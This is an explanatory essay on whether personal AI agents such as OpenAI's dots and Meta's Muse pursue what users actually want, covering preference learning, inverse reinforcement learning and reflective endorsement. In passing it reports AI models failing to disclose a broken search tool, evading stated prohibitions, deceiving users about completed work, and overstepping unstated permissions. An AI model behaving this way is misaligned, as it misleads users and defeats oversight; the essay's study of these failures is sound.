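# Can an AI assistant be trusted to pursue what its user actually wants, and how could that be verified?

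## What personal AI assistants do and what it would mean to trust one

A personal AI assistant is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that helps a person in many parts of life by giving advice or carrying out tasks, such as answering email, planning a trip, or disputing a bill. People call it an agent when it acts without someone directing each step. The person or group it acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics for anyone who hands a job to somebody else.

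Suppose a traveller asks such an assistant for "the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington" and lets it buy the ticket. The assistant finds the lowest fare on sale, but the ticket is non-refundable and the route includes a very long layover. Asking whether the assistant did what the traveller wanted raises three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

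The traveller asked for the lowest fare. Most people who type that request also care about sleep and about being able to change their plans, but don't think to say so. A student with little money and a free weekend, though, might be delighted with this ticket. Inspecting the software could not settle what the traveller wanted, because that depends on facts about the traveller.

Even if everyone agrees that the traveller wanted a cheap but bearable trip, the system may not have pursued that target. The assistant's objective, meaning whatever its behaviour is organised to bring about, may instead have been to match the literal words of the request, finish the task quickly, produce a reply that the traveller would rate highly, or make a sale that earns somebody a commission.

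The traveller can't tell which of these objectives the assistant is pursuing from one ticket, because any of them could have produced it. Even a better ticket would be only weak evidence that the assistant is serving the traveller, since an assistant that steers towards commissions will also buy a sensible ticket whenever it earns a commission.

Much of the present debate about personal AI assistants goes back to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length paper by more than fifty researchers, most of them at Google. It defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, "in line with the user's expectations". Users give instructions in ordinary sentences, which leave a lot out, and an assistant can carry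 one misreading through many steps before the user sees a result. Gabriel and colleagues expected the potential for accidents from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions to grow with the assistant's autonomy.

The last clause of the definition sets the standard as the user's expectations, which include things the user doesn't say. The traveller didn't mention layovers but surely expected something about them. But the definition only describes an assistant's function, and an assistant can perform its function badly, just as a knife for cutting bread can be blunt. Gabriel and colleagues also didn't think that only the user's expectations counted. On their view, an aligned assistant has to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, so even knowing exactly what the traveller expected would not fully determine what the assistant ought to do.

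### What assistants could do by late 2026

The definition was partly a forecast in April 2024, but by the end of 2026 two large companies were selling or giving away products that fit it. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI unveiled its own agents, called dots, on 29 September. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, their tasks include scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and writing software, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff.

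A dot runs on its own computer in OpenAI's data centres, with its own browser, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that powers dots, describes them as handling recurring work, following up by text message, email and the workplace chat program Slack, and often passing parts of a job to subagents, AI agents working under the first. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. To set one up, the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

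Dots gained new abilities quickly after the launch. In late October, OpenAI began letting them text some American subscribers unprompted, with updates they select as relevant. In November, it added a way for dots to make purchases, each of which needs the user's approval and a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). On 2 December, the company extended dots from its more expensive subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that they could now also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords.

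Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a similar agent for a wider public, one that sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates on the user's behalf, keeps working after the user closes the app, and checks with them before it sends a message or buys something. When Muse pays through the payments company Stripe, the user approves the total in the chat and Muse has no access to the card number. It also stores details that the user mentioned only once. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse suggests a menu and accounts for the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Most uses are free, and Meta plans to earn money from a cut of transactions.

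The traveller's case begins with a request, but much of what these companies now advertise does not. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought weeks ago is selling for $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund claim once the user agrees. Few people would object to that, but since nobody asked for it, there is no request to compare the result with, as there was when the assistant booking the flight followed the traveller's words and missed the point. The assistant has to work out the user's goal from whatever it has gathered about them, and the user may never learn what else it could have noticed and passed over.

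### Where an assistant's behaviour comes from

Developers don't write the user's wants into an assistant at any stage, though it would help if they did. The way they build assistants makes this fairly clear. Companies order and combine the steps differently and publish few details, but the outline is well known.

In the first step, pretraining, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights) learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. To predict well, it has to learn a great deal about the world, including how airlines price tickets and what travellers complain about. The pretrained network can continue a text as a careful travel agent would or as a swindler would, depending on how the text begins. It has information about travellers in general but no particular tendency to serve any one of them.

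Next, developers use human judgement. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, many thousands of times over. From these picks the developers train a second network, the preference model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula for turning scores into predictions is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

where x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, the model predicts a coin toss. If A leads by two points, it predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The developers then train the assistant by reinforcement learning: it produces answers, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores.

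The formula contains a prompt and two answers, but no term for the person asking. Unless the prompt describes the traveller, the score reflects what the people comparing answers tended to like, and they were judging text about a flight they would never take. The score is a measurable proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly, and training hard on approval also has side effects, such as flattery.

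Developers also train on a written specification, which sets out how the assistant should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. Developers can train the model to reason about the rules before it answers, or grade its answers against them. In its short account of how it trained GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits the model's ability to reason with helping it follow the company's guidelines and policies. A specification can require an assistant to ask before spending money, or to admit when it has failed. But OpenAI counts 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week, and a document written for all of them can't include each person's preferences, such as how a particular traveller feels about airports. At best, it can describe how the assistant should find out what a user wants.

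Only the last step, when someone uses the assistant, involves the traveller. The model's weights normally don't change at this point. Instead, the product gives the model text that includes the company's standing instructions, the request, notes saved from earlier conversations, and perhaps the contents of a calendar or an inbox. This text contains information about the traveller, but that information is only evidence of what they want, and the earlier training determines how the model interprets it. For example, a saved note that the traveller once sat through a long layover in Dallas could equally mean that they don't mind layovers or that they never want another one.

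Training may give an assistant a general disposition to work out what its user wants and then pursue it. If so, nobody needs to build each user's wishes into the assistant, just as nobody builds a client's wishes into a good human travel agent. This may well be true to a large extent, since assistants clearly guess right much of the time. But someone still has to check whether training produced that disposition.

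OpenAI has tested part of this by giving dots chains of related tasks in a single persistent workspace, with five or ten tasks between the first and the last. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer the current limits from business records, earlier decisions, its standing rules on when to ask for confirmation, and common sense. No run ended in a severe breach. Moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one or editing a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten.

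Some of that rise may occur simply because a longer chain gives the model more chances to overstep. OpenAI also found that giving the model an explicit allowance for reasoning improved results on the longer chains, and it says a reasonable user may not strongly object to the lapses. Even so, an always-on agent works through far more than a dozen tasks, and the test resembles the traveller's situation, where nobody had stated the limits that mattered.

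### Trusting its skill and trusting its aims

To trust an assistant with a job is to believe that it can do the job and that it will use its ability to pursue what the user wants. Someone can hold either belief without the other. For example, a traveler has reason to trust the ability of an excellent travel agent who lives on airline commissions, but some reason to doubt that the agent will put the traveler's interests first. A devoted nephew who can't use the booking site would try to get what the traveler wants but lacks the ability.

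Both kinds of failure occur, and they can look alike from the outside. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) cites Summer Yue, a Meta employee who reported that an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Axios treats the deletion as inadvertent, which would make it a failure of competence, though a single anecdote can hardly rule out other explanations.

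Some other results are hard to explain by lack of skill. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a web search, with the search tool broken, and measured how often the final answer failed to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed to mention it 77.8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 1.6% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time under time budgets like those dots use. An assistant that behaved like the older model would confidently tell a traveller which flight was cheapest without having looked at any fares. The model was not at fault for the broken tool, but reporting it takes little ability, so the failure was one of candour towards the user. The percentages cannot show whether anything like intent was behind it.

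According to the same document, however, when a warning prohibited an action, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, kept trying to get round the prohibition in 15% to 17% of runs at every time budget tested. Failures in the chained tasks could be blamed on the difficulty of guessing unstated limits, but here the warning stated the limit.

Newer models do not reliably improve on this side, either. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in the Platformer newsletter, recounts that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI built dots on the older model instead. More skill can also make matters worse when an assistant's aims are slightly off, because the assistant becomes better at getting the wrong thing, for example in a negotiation.

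Trust also differs from reliance. People rely on an assistant when they hand over the inbox and stop reading what goes out. Trust is warranted when the evidence supports it, but people can rely heavily on a system with hardly any evidence, or refuse one that would have served them well. Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about agents, describes how reliance starts. She set up a dot on her phone almost by accident, gave it no further input, and began to receive observations that amazed her. Those observations are decent evidence of competence, at least at spotting things she was glad to hear about. They are much weaker evidence of the agent's aims, because an agent built to keep her subscribed would have sent the useful notifications too, just like one built to be useful to her.

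People also tend to trust an assistant with more kinds of task than their evidence supports. Twenty well-chosen fares are a good reason to let the assistant choose the next one, but a weaker reason to let it negotiate a lease, where the stakes are higher and mistakes take longer to surface. Even a long run of successful errands can be almost worthless as evidence of the assistant's aims if, each time, the best ticket for the traveller was also the best one for the assistant's actual objective. The informative cases are those where the best tickets differ, and a traveller who sees only the chosen ticket can't identify them.

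## What instructions and choices reveal about a user's wants

The traveller who typed "the cheapest flight" gave the assistant evidence of what they wanted. The tickets they bought in earlier years, if the assistant can see them, are another kind of evidence and may well conflict with the first. Economists call what a person says they want a stated preference, and a prompt to an AI system is one. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. If the traveller took ticket A when ticket B was on offer, the choice reveals a preference for A over B. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* points out that nobody observes the preference itself in either case, and that only revealed preferences refer to actual choices, which excludes answers about what somebody would choose in an imagined situation.

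### What an instruction leaves out

In law and economics, the standard for an instruction that leaves nothing out is the complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action it might take in every state of the world. Real contracts don't do this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

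Their reasons for such gaps fit the traveller's request quite well, although they were writing about the reward functions that developers give to machines. People can't think of every contingency, and working through the ones they can think of takes effort. A traveller who had to rank every combination of fare, layover and refund rule might as well book the flight themselves. Some conditions are hard to describe, such as how tired is too tired. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to decide once they know more. "Cheapest" may mean "find out what's on sale, then check with me", in which case the assistant should not have bought a ticket yet.

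A longer prompt therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models, partly because nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone put a value on each. Contracts between people work anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to fill gaps in the same way, and current assistants do a fair amount of this. But an implied term reflects what people usually mean. An implied term against long layovers would suit most travellers, but the student with a free weekend would miss a ticket they would have loved.

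### What a choice leaves out

Choices have consequences, so they are harder to dismiss than statements. But they also depend on the options available. If the traveller once accepted an eleven-hour layover because the only other flight cost $900 more, the receipt shows the layover but not the price of the other flight. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite earlier work in which wrong assumptions about the available options had catastrophic effects in some cases.

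People also make mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The obvious explanation is that the student misjudged how long writing takes, but taken at face value, their behaviour would show that they wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it.

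According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, the consensus among economists before the 1980s was that a person's preferences rank every pair of outcomes, never contradict one another, ignore irrelevant features of the situation, and show up in choices. Behavioural research then found that people's choices systematically violate these assumptions. If the traveller buys one ticket when the website sorts by price and another when it sorts by duration, it is hard to say which purchase reveals the preference. The traveller may not even have a settled preference, since people may form preferences at the moment of choosing, though researchers still argue about that.

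### Prompts against past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether a user's instructions or choices are more useful to an AI agent. The flight from Melbourne to Washington is their example, but their experiment used lotteries for small sums of money.

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online and had them choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The subjects then wrote a prompt, in their own words, to guide an AI agent that would choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices while writing. Afterwards they chose for themselves from 13 new, similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would score the agents against these choices. The bonus came from one lottery picked by either the subject or one of the agents, so subjects had a financial incentive to write an informative prompt. Ellis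 and Huang dropped six people whose prompts held no information and 23 who had pasted text in, which left 267.

Each subject had two agents, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agent given the subject's 13 past choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent given the prompt predicted 71%. The gap is small but very unlikely to be chance. An agent given no information about the subject predicted 65%, so the choices added nine points and the prompt six. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to catch departures from standard theory. With two choices from easy pairs, the agent predicted only 68%.

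Ellis and Huang then had Claude write a prompt for each subject from the 13 choices. An agent working from these prompts reached 73%, not significantly different from the result with the choices themselves. They conclude that the subjects had trouble putting their preferences into words. That is reasonable, and the subjects' prompts averaged only 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. But Claude's prompts summarized the choices, so they show that text can convey the information, not that the subjects knew it about themselves and failed to write it down. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, the main results held, except that its prompts did no better than the subjects' own.

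Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Each subject also had to decide which agent should act for them. When one agent was better, 56% of subjects picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most subjects picked the agent they believed was better, but those beliefs were often wrong.

The experiment scores an agent as correct when it predicts what the subject chose, so it treats even mistaken choices as what the subject wanted. Suppose someone writes "take the higher average payment", means it, and then chooses a guaranteed payment with a lower average in the second round. An agent that follows the prompt is scored as wrong, though arguably it did what the subject wanted.

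The data loosely fit this worry. Ellis and Huang counted how often each subject switched preferences in ways that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, does not allow. Among subjects who never did so, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional switch went with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent given the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects who switch more have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. These subjects may also just make more systematic mistakes, which could be predicted from their past choices but not from a sincere prompt.

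It is unclear how far these findings apply to everyday delegation. A lottery consists of amounts and probabilities, all on the screen, and the result affects nobody else. Booking a flight can involve sleep, a sister's birthday and a dislike of one airport. That makes a prompt harder to write, so the advantage of choices might grow. But an assistant would also need more choices to work out which consideration mattered, and few people have made many choices as similar to their next decision as these lotteries were to each other. The traveller's last trip to Washington, for example, may have been for a funeral, which would make it a poor guide to booking the next one.

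The lotteries also didn't test when an agent should act and when it should ask. For jobs that people have never handed over, researchers have no past choices to study and have to rely on what people say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical scenarios from daily life, and warns that their answers may change once they experience an agent's errors and benefits.

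### When people misjudge their own reasons

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied a more ordinary task, deciding which emails an AI should help to answer. They used 16 scenarios, written by GPT-5, that covered every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether it was laborious or quick to answer, whether the sender was more or less important, and whether it was routine or novel. Fifty people who handle email at work imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. Each person saw 15 pairs of emails and picked the one in each pair they would rather have help with, for a total of 750 comparisons. They then ranked the four features by importance.

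Urgency ranked first, but its correlation with how strongly people preferred help was about zero, compared with 0.597 for effort. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and so easy to remember, and that a deadline sounds like a more professional reason for wanting help than not feeling like doing the work.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, where 1 is the most important, so people ranked the two almost equally. The correlations rest on only 16 scenarios, and an average near zero can result from people leaning in opposite directions. Relying on what people said also seems to reduce predictive accuracy only modestly. Weighting the features by people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, against 61.3% for weights based on behaviour. Some of that gap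 may come from the method, because Lai and colleagues turned the nearly tied ranks into weights of 40% and 30%, and seem to have taken the behavioural weights from the same comparisons they were predicting.

Nobody in the study received a draft or sent an email. The 750 choices also concerned imagined cases, so they were not revealed preferences under the strict definition. The study found that people's general accounts of their judgements did not fully match the judgements they made about particular emails. This still matters for an assistant with a settings page, because users answer a question like "When would you like help?" with a general account.

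### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that even knowing exactly what the traveller would say and do in every possible situation would not settle what the traveller wants.

One model divides a person into a goal and a planner. The goal, R, gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a goal into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. A planner and a goal fit the person's observed behaviour, π, when p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner meets this condition, because we can choose the planner that produces π whatever goal it receives.

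A user might always type "cheapest" but, when given two tickets to choose from, always buy the more expensive one. This behavior has several possible explanations.

| Goal | How the user decides | What the assistant should buy |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Sensibly, and "cheapest" is just a manner of speaking | The more comfortable ticket |
| A low fare | Gives in to the nicer flight at the checkout | The cheaper ticket |
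| A low fare | Always takes the worst option for the goal | The cheaper ticket |
| A high fare | Flawlessly | The dearest ticket on sale |
| Nothing | Buys the dearer ticket regardless | Either |

The instruction doesn't settle which goal the user has, because typing "cheapest" is another action that any goal can explain when paired with a suitable planner. Treating the instruction as sincere already requires an assumption about how people act on their goals.

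Scientists choosing among explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. But every explanation has to reproduce the user's behaviour, and one in which the user wants nothing does little more than that, so hardly any can be shorter. The explanation that the user gave in to temptation at the checkout also has to specify when the user is tempted and how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that empty explanations, like the one in which the user wants nothing, are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. They argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanations are more complex, because human biases are intricate and people disagree about what counts as rational.

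Simplicity also doesn't help distinguish a goal from its opposite. One program could assign the more expensive ticket a value of 1 and the cheaper one 0, with a planner that picks the highest value. Another could assign the more expensive ticket −1 and the cheaper one 0, with a planner that picks the lowest. Both programs have the user buying the more expensive ticket, and they are about equally long.

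The same choice can sometimes plausibly serve opposite goals. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better.

### What it costs to narrow the field

People work out what their friends want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative" assumptions about what others are likely to want and the mistakes they tend to make. A developer can build these assumptions into an AI system, which can't learn them from observation alone.

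Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions that would be enough to infer a person's goal from their choices. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the opposite goal, so they added either that the person comes fairly close to getting what they want, or that the system already knows their goal in some tasks. If an assistant knew that the traveller wanted a cheap sofa and saw them overspend on that too, it would have some reason to attribute the more expensive tickets to weak self-control when buying. The inference works only if the traveller shops for sofas and flights in the same way, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

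They simulated people with various biases moving around a small grid, and trained a neural network to learn how each one planned. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned inexactly, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

The more common approach is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. With two options, this gives the same formula that developers use to train preference models. If the cheaper ticket is better for the user by one point, the formula predicts that they will still buy the more expensive one about 27% of the time. Ten expensive tickets in a row would then have roughly a two-in-a-million chance, so the system will conclude with great confidence that the user prefers them. But if the website preselects the more expensive ticket and the user never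 notices, the same mistake recurs every time, and each purchase makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found something similar in simulations. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself, and some biases even made a person's goals easier to infer when the system knew about them. Skalse and Abate proved that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred goal. Their result shows only that this is possible, so a typical assistant may not go badly wrong. But nobody has an error-free model of human behaviour, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody realistically will. It adds that errors in the model matter less when the aim is only to imitate someone. An assistant can buy what the traveller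 would have bought without modelling their mistakes, but it will repeat those mistakes.

Language models can overestimate how rationally people choose, even though they are trained on a great deal of writing about human error. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 on thousands of choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of what people would choose had a correlation of 0.94 with picking the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Newer models may do better at this. In a separate task, GPT-4o's inferences about what people wanted, based on what they chose, matched those of human judges almost perfectly, because people also overestimate one another's rationality. An assistant can therefore misjudge what its user wants by making the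 same assumptions about human error that people make.

Assistants already have to resolve such conflicts. Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both the prompt and the past choices. When the two implied different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute this to differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. A user who says "cheapest" but buys the more expensive ticket might get a different flight depending on which company's model books it. Deciding which flight is right would require knowing something beyond the user's words and purchases, such as which of the two the user would stand by after thinking it over.

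## Preferences a user would endorse on reflection

A reflectively endorsed preference is one a person would stand by after informed and unpressured thought. Someone who types "cheapest" and then buys a more expensive ticket might decide on reflection that they had been weak at the checkout, or that they had never cared much about the fare. Such preferences are an attractive target for an assistant because they could be used to correct both the instruction and the purchase.

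People sometimes want things they wish they didn't want. Few feel this way about direct flights, so that example makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose instead that a smoker asks their assistant to order cigarettes, and another user asks at 11 p.m. for one more hour of a video feed. Both requests are clear and match what the person has done on many earlier days, so their words and choices agree. But many smokers wish they didn't smoke, and many people are annoyed with themselves when they put the phone down at midnight.

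### Three accounts of what reflection adds

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting to smoke is a first-order desire, and wanting to have that desire, or to be rid of it, is a second-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. His example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, to understand his patients better, but does not want to act on it.

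Frankfurt compared an addict who hates his craving, an addict who is delighted with it, and a "wanton" who never considers which of his desires he ought to act on. If a smoker who asks an assistant to order cigarettes resembles the addict who hates his craving, the order conflicts with another of the smoker's desires, one that seems more their own. If the smoker is content with the craving, the assistant should order the cigarettes. The assistant could ask which kind of smoker the user is, because people already hold these attitudes and can often report them.

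The account is less useful for the person watching videos, who may never have decided whether they want the desire for another clip to move them. Second-order desires can also be bad guides. In course notes on the essay, a lecturer at Pomona College asks whether such desires are always what a person really wants, and why anyone should stop at the second order. Someone brought up to think of all leisure as laziness might wish they didn't enjoy the feed, yet still be better off for spending an hour on it. Frankfurt was explaining free will, though, and didn't offer his theory as a guide to whose wishes to serve.

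Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) proposes that what is good for someone is roughly what a fully informed version of them, reasoning without mistakes, would want their actual self to want. This applies even when the person has never thought about the matter. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. His fully informed version, "Lonnie-Plus", knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

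The informed self advises the actual self, and its advice can differ from what it would choose for itself. A fully informed version of the smoker may not want to smoke at all. But if the actual smoker has a job interview in an hour and would spend it in withdrawal, the informed self might well want them to smoke today and quit next week. It might also want a contented smoker to stop, even though that smoker has no second-order desire that supports stopping. With the video feed, the informed self would know how much the lost sleep will hurt tomorrow and how much the user needs to unwind, so it could want them either to stop or to keep watching.

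Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a more ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He meant it as a goal for a future superintelligent machine that would act for humanity as a whole, but it starts from individuals. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the person they wished they were. The last condition means that their character may change as well as their information. For example, if someone wishes they were a non-smoker, their extrapolated volition is, almost by definition, not to smoke.

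The result is stranger for the video feed, because a quicker and wiser version of the user might find every clip dull and choose an evening that would bore the actual user. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He also saw that knowing the wish doesn't settle how to help. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper could hand him box B, tell him about the mistake, let him look inside both boxes, or let him choose wrongly and learn to be more careful.

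### The argument for serving the user's considered view

All three accounts could support the same argument about assistants, which has four premises:

1. An assistant should serve what the user would endorse on good reflection.
2. Its developers can describe good reflection without presupposing the result.
3. Good reflection ends in roughly one place.
4. The assistant can estimate where that is.

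If all four premises hold, the assistant has a target that does not depend on careless prompts or bad habits. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

The trouble with serving the user's reflective preferences is paternalism. Adults may legally smoke. If an assistant quietly orders nicotine gum for a smoker because it thinks they would approve on reflection, it is serving an imagined version of the user instead of the actual one. This would be objectionable even if the assistant were right about what the smoker would approve of on reflection.

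Defenders of the reflective standard can reply that most people, on reflection, want the final say over their own lives. A smoker who fully understood the risks may want to quit without wanting an assistant to refuse to buy them cigarettes. Under this standard, the assistant should usually give information and then do as the user asks. The clearest exception is a user who said that morning, "Don't let me watch after eleven, whatever I tell you later." An assistant that refuses the extra hour is following an instruction the user has already thought about to some extent. Other users would welcome being overruled but have never said so, which leaves the assistant with only its own prediction. The standard may be right about what would benefit these users, but it is a weak justification for acting without asking them.

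Good reflection is also hard to describe. Suppose the smoker spends an hour looking at photographs of diseased lungs and then swears off cigarettes. One person will call the photographs vivid information and another will call them pressure, and their answers may depend on what they think the smoker ought to conclude. Railton's full-information account seems to avoid this problem because nobody has to select the facts.

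In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argued that full information creates worse problems. To compare possible lives, a fully informed version of a person would need to know what each one is like from the inside, but one mind can't hold some of these experiences together. Nobody can know how a sheltered life feels to the person living it while also remembering a hundred worldly ones. The informed self could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but then it would have to recover all the memories at the end and weigh them fairly. Sobel also worried that such a being might see an ordinary human life much as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

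Connie Rosati objected in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that anyone who took in all that information would change a great deal in the process. It isn't obvious why a smoker should take the word of someone so different just because that person was once the smoker.

An assistant could ask for much less than full information. Fairly few facts bear on whether to buy cigarettes, such as the risks, the cost, and what quitting is like after the first two weeks. A smoker who has learned them and slept on it is still recognisably the same person, and can say what they now think. This answers most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections. But somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant and how vividly to present them. Users could make some of these decisions themselves, since most people can say when they trust their own judgement, and few would say late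 at night on their phones. That would make the description of good reflection depend less on the developer's opinions, though it would hardly be neutral.

Even with a fair description, what a person endorses may depend on the order in which they consider things. If the person with the video feed first thinks about how tired they have been all week, they may see an hour of clips as making tomorrow worse. If they first think about how lonely the week has been, they may see the same hour as the only company they've had, and accept being tired. More information wouldn't remove the problem, since it would also have to arrive in some order.

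But the premise only needs reflection to end in roughly one place. If nine out of ten sensible orders leave the smoker wanting to quit, an assistant has still learned something about the smoker. Yudkowsky similarly wanted his machine to act where extrapolated wishes converge, and he used the word "spread" for unpredictability in the extrapolation. Convergence seems plausible for cigarettes and much less so for whether to have a child or change religion. Where different orders lead to different answers, the person has no considered preference for the assistant to find, and an assistant that chooses what to mention first may create the preference it then serves.

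The last premise, that an assistant can estimate the result, assumes that there is something to estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants, and the natural response is to look for an extra assumption that would. A more sceptical view is that there are no "actual preferences" to reveal, only better and worse models of a person. On that view, nothing inside the smoker determines whether they want to quit but lack willpower or want to smoke but feel guilty.

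One can accept most of this and still keep a usable version of the premise. A model of a person can still be wrong about how that person will respond. If an assistant predicts that the smoker will be grateful for a reminder about quitting, and the smoker is furious, its model was wrong in a way that matters. In this version, the assistant forecasts what someone would say under stated conditions, which is a more modest aim than detecting a hidden quantity. Researchers can test these forecasts by creating some version of the conditions and listening to what people say.

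### Testing a model of someone's reflection

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, came fairly close to such a test. They built a system that talks with a user about how an AI agent should behave and then tries to judge new behaviour as that user would. The user first comments on a varied set of examples. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the user is paying attention to and suggests others to consider. The user responds and can revise their earlier comments. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of. Finally, a language model uses the conversation to classify new cases. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model because its verdicts could be used to train an agent.

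In the first study, 21people from the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid, where each of four agents owned an orchard, and judged whether the simulated agent was behaving "respectfully". In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm somebody. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues tested the system on 20 that it had not learned from. The comparison system chose its examples in the same way but had no reflective dialogue.

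| Study | With reflective dialogue | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour, 21 people | 68% | 59% | 9 points (5 to 13) |
| Driving dilemmas, 9 people | 65% | 53% | 12 points (4 to 27) |

The scores for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracy, which gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue clearly improved these scores. The study of nine people provides much weaker evidence. In that study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79%, although the dialogue system had only six examples. GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

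The 21 participants in the apple study also disagreed about what "respectful" means. Between them they used 12 different features to decide what counted as respectful, and only one pair used the same set. A developer's instruction to an agent to "be respectful" would therefore have meant about 20 different things to these participants. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than a coin toss.

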